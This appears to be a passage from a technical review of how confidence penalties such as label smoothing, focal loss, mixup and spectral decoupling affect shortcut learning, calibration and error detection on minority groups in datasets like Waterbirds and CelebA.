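*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) presents the most detailed theory behind this view. Gradient starvation occurs when a network learns one feature quickly, classifies most examples correctly with it, and then receives too little gradient to learn other useful features. The paper illustrates this with two crescent-shaped clouds of points. When a straight line could just barely separate the clouds, a small network used only the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights), dropout and a different optimizer did not change this.

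To define starvation formally, they approximate the network by a model that is linear in its parameters and split its behavior into separate features. Each feature has a strength in the training data and a response, which measures how much the trained model uses it. Feature i starves feature j if strengthening i lowers the final response to j. They prove that this happens under cross-entropy with weight decay when two features of unequal strength are slightly mixed across the training examples.

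Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a squared penalty on the logits. In a two-class problem, let m_i be the logit gap in favor of the true class on example i. The loss is

Σ log(1 + e^(−m_i)) + (λ/2) · Σ m_i²

To see what the penalty changes, let α_i = 1 − p_i, the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. Pezeshki and colleagues rewrite each example's cross-entropy as the maximum over α_i of H(α_i) − α_i · m_i, where H is the entropy. For given values of α, they can then solve for the best parameters exactly. Substituting the solution back leaves a problem in α alone, and gradient ascent on it changes each α_i at a rate proportional to

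with weight decay: log((1 − α_i)/α_i) − (1/λ) · Σ_j K_ij · α_j

with spectral decoupling: log((1 − α_i)/α_i) − α_i/λ

K_ij is positive if fitting example j also helps to fit example i, as it does for two landbirds on land. With weight decay, the sum over j ties each example to all the others, so a feature that many examples share can satisfy them together. Spectral decoupling removes the sum, and each α_i then depends only on itself. (The path of α differs from the path of ordinary training, but both lead to the same solution.)

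Setting the second expression to zero gives m_i = α_i/λ, which has the same solution for minority and majority examples. Every training example should therefore end at about 84% confidence with λ = 0.1 and about 97% with λ = 0.01.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that these equal margins explain the method's success better than starvation does. They built a linear problem in which one input always gives the label, a second, larger input matches the label 90% of the time in training but only 10% in testing, and 298 others are noise. Standard training on 1,000 examples reached 100% accuracy in training but under 40% in testing, because the model used the second input as a shortcut for the majority and fitted the exceptions with noise. Spectral decoupling reached 100% in testing, even though the problem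 violates the starvation theory's assumption that different training examples barely overlap.

They prove that if a linear model has fewer parameters than training examples and gives every example the same margin, it must ignore both the shortcut and the noise. The guarantee fails for models with far more parameters than examples, which modern networks usually have. In the bird example, a network could add a memorized amount r to the margin of each minority image. The margins would then be equal if b + h = b − h + r, so the network could keep a shortcut of strength h = r/2. Whether a penalty weakens the shortcut in a real network is therefore an empirical question.

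### What spectral decoupling achieved on group-shift data

Pezeshki and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Group DRO, which uses group labels in training, reached 87.8% in the worst group.

The penalty in this experiment pulled the logits toward a chosen value γ, whereas the plain penalty pulls them toward zero. Both γ and the strength λ differed between the two hair colors. Pezeshki and colleagues chose the four values that gave the best worst-group performance (λ = 0.088 and γ = 0.44 for one class, λ = 0.012 and γ = 2.5 for the other), so tuning used group labels even though the training loss didn't. Separate settings for each class can also compensate for the rarity of blond people in the data. Since the worst group is blond men, a general shift toward answering "blond" would raise accuracy on that group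 even if the network relied on gender as much as before.

Puli and colleagues also used class-specific settings, because they expected a single limit on all margins to favor the more common class. But they tuned the learning rate and weight decay of the standard model as well, which made it a much stronger baseline. They also repeated the comparison, tuning on class labels alone. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over two runs.

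| Labels used for tuning | Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group and class | Standard | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 |
| Group and class | Spectral decoupling | 81.4 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| Class only | Standard | 57.5 | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| Class only | Spectral decoupling | 70.3 | 78.7 | 67.8 |

Against the better baseline, the gain on CelebA shrinks from 43 points to about 9, but all three datasets show gains with either kind of tuning. Three other losses that discourage large margins also beat standard training every time. The best standard model on CelebA also had relatively low confidence. It came from the thirteenth of 20 passes through the data in a run with a high learning rate, when the loss was still about 0.4 in both the majority and the minority, equivalent to a probability of roughly 67% for the true label.

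This is the best evidence for the view, and it concerns accuracy. Puli and colleagues recommend a loss that falls up to some margin and rises beyond it, but they did not test label smoothing or the entropy-based penalty, which both have this property.

Pezeshki and colleagues came closer to testing confidence itself in an experiment with handwritten digits. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Each digit was red or green, and color matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% in testing. Test accuracy was 23.7% with standard training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling. The best possible accuracy was 75% because a quarter of the labels were wrong.

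Pezeshki and colleagues then tested both networks on images with the color but no digit. Each got 9.4% right, so both had learned the shortcut. Prediction entropy was 0.00 for the standard network and 0.41 for the penalized one. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, 0.41 corresponds to about 86% confidence, so the penalty lowered confidence in shortcut errors but left it far above the accuracy. Since nearly all the answers were wrong, the test can't show whether confidence fell more on errors than on correct answers. They also tuned every method on the test distribution, and they present the results only as a probe of what the networks had learned.

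### Mixup and calibration across many small groups

For mixup, the most extensive evidence on small groups comes from census data. Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025), in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL*, trained small networks to predict whether a person has a job and whether their income exceeds the state median. They used 40 datasets for each task, one for each of ten US states in each of four years. The groups were racial groups, disabled people and disabled members of each racial group. There were up to 81 groups at a time, and up to 55 of them each made up no more than 0.25% of the data.

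Halevy and colleagues measured multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated overall and within every group on a list. They sorted each group's predictions into ranges of ten percentage points and compared the average prediction in each range with the actual rate. For example, if a model gives some disabled people a 60% to 70% chance of having a job, averaging 63%, then about 63% of them should have one. A group's violation is its largest gap in any range, and the main results use the group with the largest violation.

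They compared plain mixup with Fair Mixup, which blends members of a group with non-members and penalizes differences between the predictions for the two. Their summary score averages the percentage increase in balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) and the percentage reduction in the worst group's violation. Plain mixup beat the baseline in nine of ten combinations of task and group list, with scores between 1.2 and 3.2. The exception was employment with disabled people as the only group, where it scored −23.2. Fair Mixup beat the baseline only in that case and did worse in the other nine.

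The highest score, 14.22, came from mixup combined with post-processing on the income task with the larger racial groups. Post-processing uses held-out data to correct the predictions for each group and range. The worst group's violation fell from 0.666 to 0.475, and balanced accuracy fell from 79.8% to 79.3%. Post-processing alone scored 9.97, so mixup contributed the smaller part of the combined score.

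A violation of 0.475 still means that the worst group's predictions in some range were off by almost 48 percentage points on average. Some of this is probably noise, since the smallest groups in the study had only about 30 members. The raw violations also don't fully match the summary scores. In the case where mixup scored −23.2, mixup and the baseline had the same raw violation, 0.121.

Even a clear result here would not directly apply to shortcut errors, because these groups are small but not defined by a misleading cue. If the groups are the two Waterbirds backgrounds, a classifier that uses only the background can be perfectly multicalibrated on the training data and still misclassify every waterbird on land with 98.4% confidence. Using "waterbirds on land" as a group doesn't help either, because all its members are waterbirds by definition, so only a 100% predicted probability of "waterbird"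 would be calibrated.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, found this problem in chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the shortcut was a chest drain, which doctors use to treat it. Standard training calibrates predictions for patients with and without a drain to each group's disease rate in the training data. When the two groups have equal rates in the test data, the model therefore overestimates the risk for patients with a drain and underestimates it for the others. After Kina and Petersen recalibrated both groups to the same rate, the probability that a sick patient without a drain scored higher than a healthy patient with one rose from 0.23 to 0.73. The probability that a sick patient with a drain scored higher than a healthy patient without one fell from 0.995 to 0.73. The correction requires knowing which patients have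 a drain.

### The missing measurement of confidence on minority errors

No published test of label smoothing or an entropy-based penalty appears to report confidence on minority groups defined by a shortcut. Part of the case that label smoothing helps these groups is theoretical. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) argues that label smoothing can lead a model to learn more diverse features, but does not show that the extra features are the ones that define the label.

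Recent experiments mostly score the whole test set. *PENEX* (2025) compares a different regularizer with the confidence penalty on six image and text datasets and reports accuracy and calibration error for each dataset as a whole. Overall calibration error can fall even when accuracy does too. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) tests a related smoothing method on CIFAR-100 with randomly corrupted labels. Calibration error fell in all four comparisons with cross-entropy, but accuracy rose in only one. In the worst case, expected calibration error fell from 16.0 to 9.7 points while accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.0%.

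The missing measurement is simple to make. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reports the overconfidence gap separately for each combination of ethnicity and education in a survey. For XGBoost, a decision-tree method, the gap ranged from 1.7 to 11.6 points across groups. The same calculation on Waterbirds or CelebA, with and without a penalty, would show how much confidence falls in each group. Splitting the results by correct and wrong answers would show whether the drop comes from the wrong answers.

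## The view that confidence only shrinks everywhere

A skeptic would expect this measurement to show nothing useful. On this view, a confidence penalty lowers confidence by the same rule on every image, so a shortcut error and a correct answer that would have had equal confidence without the penalty still have equal confidence with it. Confidence scores fall, and calibration error may fall too, but the user can't find the mistakes any more easily.

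### A classifier that sees only the background

The argument is clearest for a Waterbirds classifier that can detect the background but not the bird. When trained with cross-entropy, it predicts "landbird" with 98.4% confidence on land and "waterbird" with 85.2% confidence on water, which is how often each background appears with that type of bird in the training images for that background.

On the training set, this classifier's accuracy and average confidence are both 95.0%. They also match within each background, so its ECE is zero. Yet it misclassifies all 240 minority images, and the 56 waterbirds on land get its highest confidence.

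The test set has 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background, according to *ExMap* (2024). The classifier gets each kind of bird right on one background and wrong on the other, so its accuracy drops to 50%. Its average confidence is 91.8%, so it is overconfident by 41.8 points.

### What the penalties change

Suppose the same classifier is trained with a confidence penalty and again reaches the lowest possible loss. Under label smoothing with α = 0.1, its confidence on each background is 0.9p + 0.05, where p is the share of birds on that background that belong to the predicted class. That gives 93.6% on land and 81.7% on water.

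Focal loss with γ = 2 shrinks confidence much more. Inverting the correction formula from Charoenphakdee and colleagues gives best outputs of 82.3% on land and 65.8% on water.

The table also includes an entropy penalty and, for comparison, the cross-entropy classifier with its logits divided by 2.7. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Classifier that sees only the background | Confidence on land | Confidence on water | Overconfidence gap, test set | ECE, training set |
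|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 98.4 | 85.2 | 41.8 | 0 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 93.6 | 81.7 | 37.6 | 4.5 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 82.3 | 65.8 | 24.0 | 17.0 |
| Entropy penalty, β = 1 | 77.0 | 68.4 | 22.7 | 20.2 |
| Cross-entropy, temperature 2.7 | 82.2 | 65.6 | 23.9 | 17.1 |

On the balanced test set, every penalty narrows the gap, and focal loss nearly halves it. The classifier was already calibrated on data with the training proportions, so every penalty makes calibration worse there. Whether a penalty seems to improve calibration here therefore depends on the mix of groups in the evaluation data, even though the classifier's predictions are the same in every row.

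The focal-loss classifier's low average overconfidence on land backgrounds could easily mislead readers. Its confidence there is 82.3%, only 4.5 points too high, because 77.8% of the test-set birds on land are landbirds. But it misclassifies every waterbird on land with the same 82.3% confidence it has when it correctly classifies a landbird on land.

### Why rescaling cannot separate errors from correct answers

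The ranking argument applies to any model, including one whose predictions depend on the bird. Let s(x) be the model's confidence on image x, and let φ be an increasing function that turns it into a new confidence. The images with s(x) ≥ t are exactly those with φ(s(x)) ≥ φ(t), so accuracy at each level of coverage stays the same, overall and in every group.

In the table, each penalty applies such an increasing function to the cross-entropy confidence. AUROC on the test set is 0.78 in every row, entirely because of the difference between backgrounds. Answers on land have higher confidence and are also right more often because the test set contains more landbirds than waterbirds. Within either background, AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

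Suppose the operator lets the classifier answer only the more confident half of the test images and sends the rest to the reviewer. With or without any of the penalties in the table, the classifier then answers every image with a land background and no others. Accuracy rises from 50% on all images to 77.8% on those it answers. The reviewer receives all 2,255 landbirds on water, which the classifier got wrong, but none of the 642 waterbirds on land, which the classifier also mislabels.

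Even a function that isn't increasing would fail for the background-only classifier. It could move all the land images below all the water images, but it couldn't separate the two kinds of bird on one background, because their scores contain no information about the bird and are therefore identical.

### Temperature scaling as a comparison

If a penalty only rescales confidence, users could get the same effect with less computation by adjusting a finished model. The usual method is temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues popularized for this purpose in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They divided the logits by a constant, the temperature T, which they chose to minimize cross-entropy on held-out data.

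The temperature T must be fitted on held-out data because networks often classify their training images perfectly. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that, in this case, cross-entropy keeps falling as T approaches zero. Fitting T on those images would therefore make the network as confident as possible.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, this one number reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5 to 1.3 points, and that of a 161-layer network on ImageNet from 6.3 to 2.0. They also tried vector scaling, which gives each class its own factor, and found that the fitted factors were nearly equal. This suggests that ordinary overconfidence is mostly a matter of overall scale, which supports the skeptic's view.

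In *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, Komisarenko and Kull (2024) prove that training with focal loss is equivalent to training with a proper loss, one that is lowest at the true probabilities, and then applying a fixed map that lowers confidence. With two classes, the map is close to temperature scaling. For γ = 2, their bounds put the equivalent temperature between about 2.45 and 3, and their fitted rule gives 2.75. In the table above, a temperature of 2.7 reproduces both focal-loss confidences to within 0.2 points.

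Label smoothing has the effect of different temperatures on land (1.54) and water (1.17), because it lowers high confidence more strongly. In this example, smoothed confidence still increases with the original confidence, so the order of the predictions doesn't change.

With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change how predictions rank by confidence, because confidence then depends on all the rival classes. Suppose there are ten classes. One image has a single serious rival, whose logit is 2 below the top one, and a second image has nine rivals that are each 6 below. Before scaling, confidence is 88% for the first image and 98% for the second. At T = 2, the order reverses, with 73% for the first and 69% for the second. In practice the effect is usually small. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* reports that temperature scaling improved the ECE of three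 networks on CIFAR-100 but hardly changed how well confidence separated their correct answers from their errors. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the separation much more.

On two-class datasets such as Waterbirds, temperature scaling can't change how a model's predictions rank by confidence. A penalized model therefore improves on temperature scaling only if it ranks predictions better than the standard model does, or makes better predictions.

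Temperature scaling also does little about a shortcut, because it adjusts every prediction with the same number. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data come from the same distribution as the test data. If the operator fits T on held-out images with the training proportions, the background-only classifier gets a temperature of one, which leaves its confidence unchanged. If the operator fits T on the balanced test set instead, the temperature is about 7.4. Confidence then drops to 64% on land, where accuracy is 78%, and to 56% on water, where accuracy is 22%, so the classifier is underconfident on land and still badly overconfident on water. Octadion and colleagues found a similar limit with prediction sets, where one threshold for all groups covered the worst group poorly.

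### Low calibration error in language models that use shortcuts

A perfectly calibrated classifier that ignores the bird is an extreme case, but language models can also have low calibration error while relying heavily on shortcuts. In *The Reliability Paradox* (2025), Bihani and Rayz fine-tuned five models (BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, ALBERT and BART) on eight text classification tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic and detecting hateful tweets.

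To identify shortcuts, they found the three tokens (words or parts of words) that contributed most to each prediction. They then ranked the tokens in each dataset by the strength of their association with each label. They counted a prediction as based on a shortcut if its most influential tokens were among the top 5% for the predicted label.

On the news task, AG News, all five models had an ECE of about 1 point, and 92% to 97% of their predictions were based on shortcuts. On the hate task, 92% to 95% were, but the ECE was between 36 and 48 points. Bihani and Rayz attribute the difference to shortcuts leading to correct answers more often on AG News. If they are right, a low ECE means that a shortcut works on the test data, not that the model has learned anything better. One model classified an article about the United States seeking better relations with "oil-rich" Venezuela as business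 instead of world news.

Bihani and Rayz also claim that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but the evidence is mixed. When judging whether sentences are grammatical, BERT had the largest share of shortcut predictions (67%) and the lowest ECE (11 points). When classifying questions by type, it again had the largest share (97%), but by far the highest ECE (39 points). Their summary measure divides the F1 score, which measures task performance, by the share of shortcut predictions, so a model can look more dependent on shortcuts just because it performs badly.

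Some of the calibration errors on two-class tasks are also hard to believe. On a film-review task, DeBERTa had an F1 score of about 95% and an ECE of 47 points. Both figures could be right only if the model gave almost all its correct answers a confidence close to 50%, which would be very unusual for a fine-tuned model. The result for AG News, a four-class task, doesn't have this problem.

The definition of a shortcut is also broad. It would include the word "awesome" in a positive review, which is a good reason to call the review positive. Bihani and Rayz didn't test any confidence penalty or report errors for minority groups, so their study doesn't address whether penalties lower confidence uniformly. It supports only one part of the skeptic's case, that calibration can look good while a model relies on shortcuts.

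### Real networks also see the bird

One objection is that no one uses a classifier that relies only on the background. Such a classifier would get every waterbird on land wrong, whereas the standard network that Sagawa and colleagues trained got most of its worst group right. The background-only classifier is closer to their network after one pass through the data, when it got nearly all of that group wrong. A fully trained network also uses some information about the bird, so its confidence can differ between two birds on the same background, and a penalty could make that difference larger or smaller.

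The calculations above also assume that each loss reaches its minimum and that the classifier uses the same information under every loss, but real training doesn't guarantee either. The proper loss inside focal loss penalizes the same mistakes by different amounts than cross-entropy does. If a network can't match the true probabilities everywhere, the two losses may lead to different trade-offs and different features. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* lists mixup and focal loss among the training methods that can change both accuracy and the ranking of predictions.

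Suppose again that the logit gap is the sum of two pieces of evidence, with strength h for the habitat and b for the bird. On land, a landbird gets a gap of h + b in favor of "landbird". A waterbird on land gets h − b, so the model misclassifies it if h is larger than b. The table compares four models that all make this shortcut error.

| Model | h | b | Confidence in "landbird" for a landbird on land | Confidence in "landbird" for a waterbird on land |
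|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.0 | 1.0 | 98% | 88% |
| Standard training, temperature 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 88% | 73% |
| A penalty that mainly weakens the habitat | 1.2 | 0.8 | 88% | 60% |
| A penalty that mainly weakens the bird | 1.8 | 0.2 | 88% | 83% |

The lower three models are equally confident about the landbird, but their confidence in the error ranges from 60% to 83%. Temperature scaling keeps the ratio of h to b fixed, while training with a penalty can raise or lower it. The skeptic claims that real penalties leave the ratio roughly unchanged. We can't tell whether this is true from the loss function alone, since the ratio depends on which features the network learns.

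### How to tell uniform from selective shrinkage

A fair test compares the penalized model with a standard model at the same average confidence. Otherwise, almost any penalty will seem to reduce confidence in shortcut errors. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) makes the related point that differences in overall confidence can hide calibration trends between models, and that temperature scaling removes this confounder.

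Choosing T the usual way, by minimizing cross-entropy, won't match the standard model's average confidence to the penalized model's. Mattei and Loureiro describe an alternative that sets T so that average confidence equals accuracy, and the same approach works with the penalized model's average confidence as the target. With two classes and no tied logits in the standard model, average confidence falls steadily from 100% toward 50% as T rises, so exactly one temperature gives the match. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that temperature scaling is the only rescaling method that is linear in the logits and never changes a predicted class, which makes it a natural reference.

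If shrinkage is uniform, confidence should separate errors from correct answers equally well in the penalized and temperature-scaled models, in every group, apart from variation between training runs. If the penalty selectively lowers confidence on shortcut errors, those errors should rank lower in confidence, relative to correct answers, than in the temperature-scaled model. A reviewer who can check only a fixed number of the least confident cases should then see more of these errors.

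The background-only classifier shows why average confidence on the minority group isn't enough for this test. A temperature of 1.30 gives its cross-entropy version the same average test confidence as label smoothing, 87.6%. Compared with this temperature-scaled version, label smoothing lowers confidence on waterbirds on land from 96.0% to 93.6%. It lowers confidence on landbirds on land by the same 2.4 points, and the ranking is identical, so the reduction only looks selective if the waterbirds are considered alone. The comparison therefore has to include correct answers on the same background, and AUROC within that background as well as across the whole test set.

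A penalty may also change which images the model gets wrong. If it corrects the least confident errors, the average confidence of the remaining errors rises, even if the model's confidence on each one is unchanged. Researchers can check for this by also comparing confidence on the images misclassified both with and without the penalty, and by reporting how many errors the penalty removed and how many it added.

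## The view that the errors become harder to detect

A confidence penalty might instead make shortcut errors rank higher in confidence, relative to correct answers, than they do in a temperature-scaled standard model. Average confidence would still fall and calibration might still improve, but a reviewer who checks the least confident cases would find fewer of the errors. Most of the evidence for this view concerns label smoothing.

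### Fewer errors overall, but more confident ones

Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and another network on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs in which the network labels every pixel. For each network, they varied only the strength of label smoothing, α. They left out mixup because it would also have altered the labels.

When the networks had to answer every case, label smoothing slightly lowered the error rate. Once they could abstain, the standard networks soon did better, and stronger smoothing widened the difference. To keep errors to at most 1% of accepted ImageNet answers, the smoothed networks had to abstain on almost every image. In one street scene, the standard and the smoothed network both mistook part of a sidewalk for road. The standard network was much less certain about those pixels than about most others, but the smoothed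 network was extremely confident about them.

### The suppression gradient

To explain this, Xia and colleagues compare how the two losses push on each logit during training. Let π_k be the probability that the model gives to class k, and let π̄_k be the true probability of that class for the image. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit k is π_k − π̄_k. Label smoothing replaces π̄_k with (1 − α)π̄_k + α/K, where K is the number of classes. Subtracting the first slope from the second gives

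[π_k − (1 − α)π̄_k − α/K] − [π_k − π̄_k] = α(π̄_k − 1/K)

Xia and colleagues call this difference the suppression gradient. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a positive value means that label smoothing holds the logit down compared with cross-entropy. The model's own probability π_k cancels out, so the suppression depends only on the class's true probability. For the predicted class, it equals α times the true probability that the prediction is right, minus α/K.

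Suppose there are ten classes, α is 0.1, and a network makes two predictions with 90% confidence, one with a 95% chance of being right and the other with a 40% chance. The suppression is 0.085 for the first and 0.03 for the second. Label smoothing therefore suppresses the reliable prediction almost three times as strongly, although a useful confidence score would require suppressing the unreliable one more.

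This imbalance does harm when a network fits some kinds of image better than others, so that predictions with equal confidence have different chances of being right. It does no harm if the network fits its softened targets perfectly, as the background-only classifier did.

Xia and colleagues found signs of the imbalance in new images. Among predictions with equal softmax confidence, the smoothed networks' largest logit tended to be higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones. In the standard ResNet-50, the two distributions were similar.

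### A misclassified waterbird on land

Training labels are certain, so π̄_k is one for the labeled class and zero for the others. With two classes, the suppression of the predicted class's logit is then α/2 if the prediction is correct and −α/2 if it is wrong.

When a network assigns probability p to "landbird" for a training image of a waterbird on land, cross-entropy pushes the "landbird" logit down with strength p, and label smoothing pushes it down with strength p − α/2. For p = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the push falls from 0.90 to 0.85. When the network correctly classifies a landbird on land with 98% confidence, cross-entropy pushes the "landbird" logit up with strength 0.02, but label smoothing pushes it down with strength 0.03. Label smoothing therefore reduces confidence in the correct answer and slightly weakens the correction of the shortcut error.

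Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, reach a similar conclusion by rewriting the loss. They show that label smoothing adds a term equal to α times the difference between the true class's logit and the average logit. One part of this term restrains the true class relative to lower-scoring classes. The other part, which they call error amplification, acts only when another class scores higher than the true class, and they argue that it makes the network reinforce its mistakes.

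Label smoothing weakens the correction of an error but never reverses it. The full loss still pushes against the wrong top logit with strength π_k − α/K, which is always positive because the top class has a probability of at least 1/K. In Zhou and colleagues' own test on ImageNet, removing the error-amplifying part raised the accuracy of a vision transformer only from 75.91% to 75.98%.

Their alternative, MaxSup, penalizes the largest logit whether or not it belongs to the true class. The table compares how MaxSup and other losses push the predicted class's logit in a two-class prediction made with 90% confidence.

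| Loss | Prediction is correct | Prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.10 up | 0.90 down |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.05 up | 0.85 down |
| MaxSup, α = 0.1 | 0.05 up | 0.95 down |
| Entropy penalty, β = 1 | 0.10 down | 1.10 down |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 0.0004 up | 1.16 down |

Of these losses, only label smoothing weakens the correction of a confident error. Focal loss can weaken the correction when the error is less confident. For example, if the network gives the wrong class 60%, the push against that class falls from 0.60 to 0.37. Mixup behaves like label smoothing when it blends two images with different labels. If 30% of a blend comes from a landbird, the push against "landbird" is p − 0.3 instead of p. The suppression-gradient argument therefore applies to softened labels, but not to every confidence penalty.

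The same arithmetic can favor the minority even under label smoothing. In the earlier example, 95 majority images have 90% probability on the true class and 5 minority images have 10%, and the minority supplies 32% of the total gradient under cross-entropy. Label smoothing at 0.1 halves the gradient from each majority image, from 0.10 to 0.05, but barely changes the gradient from each minority image, so the minority's share rises to 47%. The correction of each shortcut error is weaker, but the opposing gradient from the majority shrinks much more.

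The derivation is also of little use for understanding late training. A network that has memorized its minority images no longer misclassifies them, so the suppression is α/2 on every training image. Any harm on new images of waterbirds on land would have to come from what the network learned earlier or from how it generalizes. The experiments on new images are therefore better evidence than the derivation.

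### Confident errors on sketches

In the experiment closest to a minority-group test, Xia and colleagues combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 images from ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings of the same 1,000 classes. They tested networks trained only on photographs and accepted the most confident 10% of predictions from the combined set.

| Training | Sketches accepted, ResNet-50 | Wrong among them | Error rate, accepted sketches | Error rate, accepted photographs | Error rate, accepted sketches, vision transformer |
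|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1,148 | 74 | 6.4% | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 1,666 | 296 | 17.8% | 2.3% | 11.9% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.2 | 2,280 | 549 | 24.1% | 3.3% | 13.9% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.3 | 2,362 | 647 | 27.4% | 3.8% | 20.0% |

With the strongest smoothing, ResNet-50 accepted about twice as many sketches and misclassified a much larger share of them. Accepted errors rose almost ninefold for sketches but less than threefold for photographs, even though label smoothing lowered the error rate on the combined set when no predictions were rejected. Uniform shrinkage of confidence can't explain the result, because every row had the same number of accepted predictions, so only a change in their confidence ranking could change which ones were accepted.

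Sketches are a domain that the networks fit poorly, not a minority group defined by a shortcut. The training data contained no sketches, whereas Waterbirds contains a few waterbirds on land. A wrong answer on a sketch also doesn't have to follow any cue that predicted the label in training.

The starting points also differ. The standard ResNet-50 accepted only 2.3% of the sketches, so its confidence was already low on most of them and its confident errors could still increase. Standard networks on shortcut datasets already make many confident errors in their worst groups. The experiment shows that label smoothing can concentrate confident errors in the data a model handles worst, but the size of the effect may not carry over to Waterbirds or CelebA.

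### Mixup, focal loss and limits on logit size

*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that several methods that improve calibration make errors harder to detect. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to LogitNorm and other methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The table gives the later study's AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions on CIFAR-10, in percent and averaged over three runs.

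| Training | ResNet-110 | Wide ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.1 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| Mixup | 86.2 | 90.8 | 89.9 |
| Label smoothing | 81.4 | 83.6 | 82.8 |
| Focal loss | 90.7 | 92.2 | 92.7 |
| Penalty on logit size | 88.2 | 91.9 | 87.5 |
| LogitNorm | 88.8 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

Label smoothing did the most damage on all three networks. In the earlier study, ResNet-110's AUROC was 81.9 with label smoothing and 90.8 with cross-entropy, with standard deviations across runs of only 1.6 and 0.6 points. In the same study, AUROC fell from 92.0 to 86.0 on ConvMixer, a more recent architecture.

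Focal loss is the exception, with an AUROC slightly higher than that of cross-entropy on one network and slightly lower on the other two. On CIFAR-100, it improved the calibration of ResNet-110, cutting ECE from 15.0 to 5.7 points, but barely changed error detection, with AUROC going from 84.9 to 84.6. This is closer to the skeptic's prediction of uniform shrinkage than to the view that errors become harder to detect.

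The pattern partly fits the table of pushes. Label smoothing and mixup soften the labels and did clear harm on CIFAR-10, while focal loss doesn't change the labels and did little harm. But the penalty on logit size and LogitNorm don't soften labels either, and both lowered AUROC on every network, so something other than the suppression gradient must have caused those drops.

How much the damage matters depends on where the operator sets the threshold. Zhu and colleagues also report the share of errors accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of correct answers. On ResNet-110, this share was 43.3% for cross-entropy, 46.0% for label smoothing and 40.7% for mixup. At that threshold, the reviewer checks about 8% of cases. Mixup also let through slightly fewer errors than cross-entropy on the other two networks.

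Mixup's lower AUROC therefore comes from errors with very high confidence. These errors matter most to an operator who accepts only the most confident answers, and a reviewer who checks the least confident few percent would miss them under either kind of training. The same could be true of abstention on shortcut data, where a penalty could look harmless at 90% coverage but harmful at 20%.

### Why calibration can hide the damage

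Zhu and colleagues explain the conflict by splitting a model's expected loss into three parts. Calibration loss measures how far each confidence level is from the accuracy at that level. Grouping loss arises when predictions with the same confidence have different chances of being right. The third part comes from randomness in the labels, which no model can remove.

The model in the earlier example, which gives 97% confidence to every prediction, has almost no calibration loss. It still has grouping loss because majority and minority examples get the same confidence despite very different accuracy. According to Zhu and colleagues, label smoothing increases grouping loss because it lowers confidence in correct predictions toward the level of the errors, which improves average calibration but makes the two harder to tell apart.

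Calibration and error detection can improve together, though. Zhu and colleagues also trained ResNet-110 with two techniques that seek flat minima, which are solutions where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. One technique trains against a small worst-case change in the weights, and the other averages the weights from several points in training. Combining them raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 90.1 to 94.1 and lowered ECE from 3.8 to 0.5 points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that flat minima may weaken spurious features, which they consider a common cause of confident errors, but these experiments don't measure reliance on a known shortcut.

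Large surveys of trained models have found similar results. In *What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv tested 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that knowledge distillation improved both AUROC and ECE more than any other training method they compared. Distillation trains a network on another network's output probabilities, so it too replaces hard labels with softer ones. Softer targets may therefore not be the problem in themselves. Distillation's probabilities differ from image to image and can reflect how ambiguous each image is, whereas label smoothing softens every label by the same amount.

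Galil and colleagues also report that some of the vision transformers that ranked their errors best had used label smoothing, which would be a direct counterexample. Xia and colleagues checked the original papers and code for those models and found no sign of label smoothing. They found it in the training recipes of several models that ranked their errors badly, including EfficientNet-V2. These recipes differ in many other ways, so the survey can't show how much of the poor ranking is due to label smoothing.

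### Repairing the ranking after training

The proposed repair is logit normalization after training. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, subtract the average logit from every logit, divide by the length of the resulting vector, and use the largest entry as the score:

score = max_k (z_k − z̄) / ‖z − z̄‖_p

Here z̄ is the average logit and ‖·‖_p is the p-norm, which generalizes ordinary length. It is the p-th root of the sum of the entries' absolute values, each raised to the power p. The user chooses p using held-out data.

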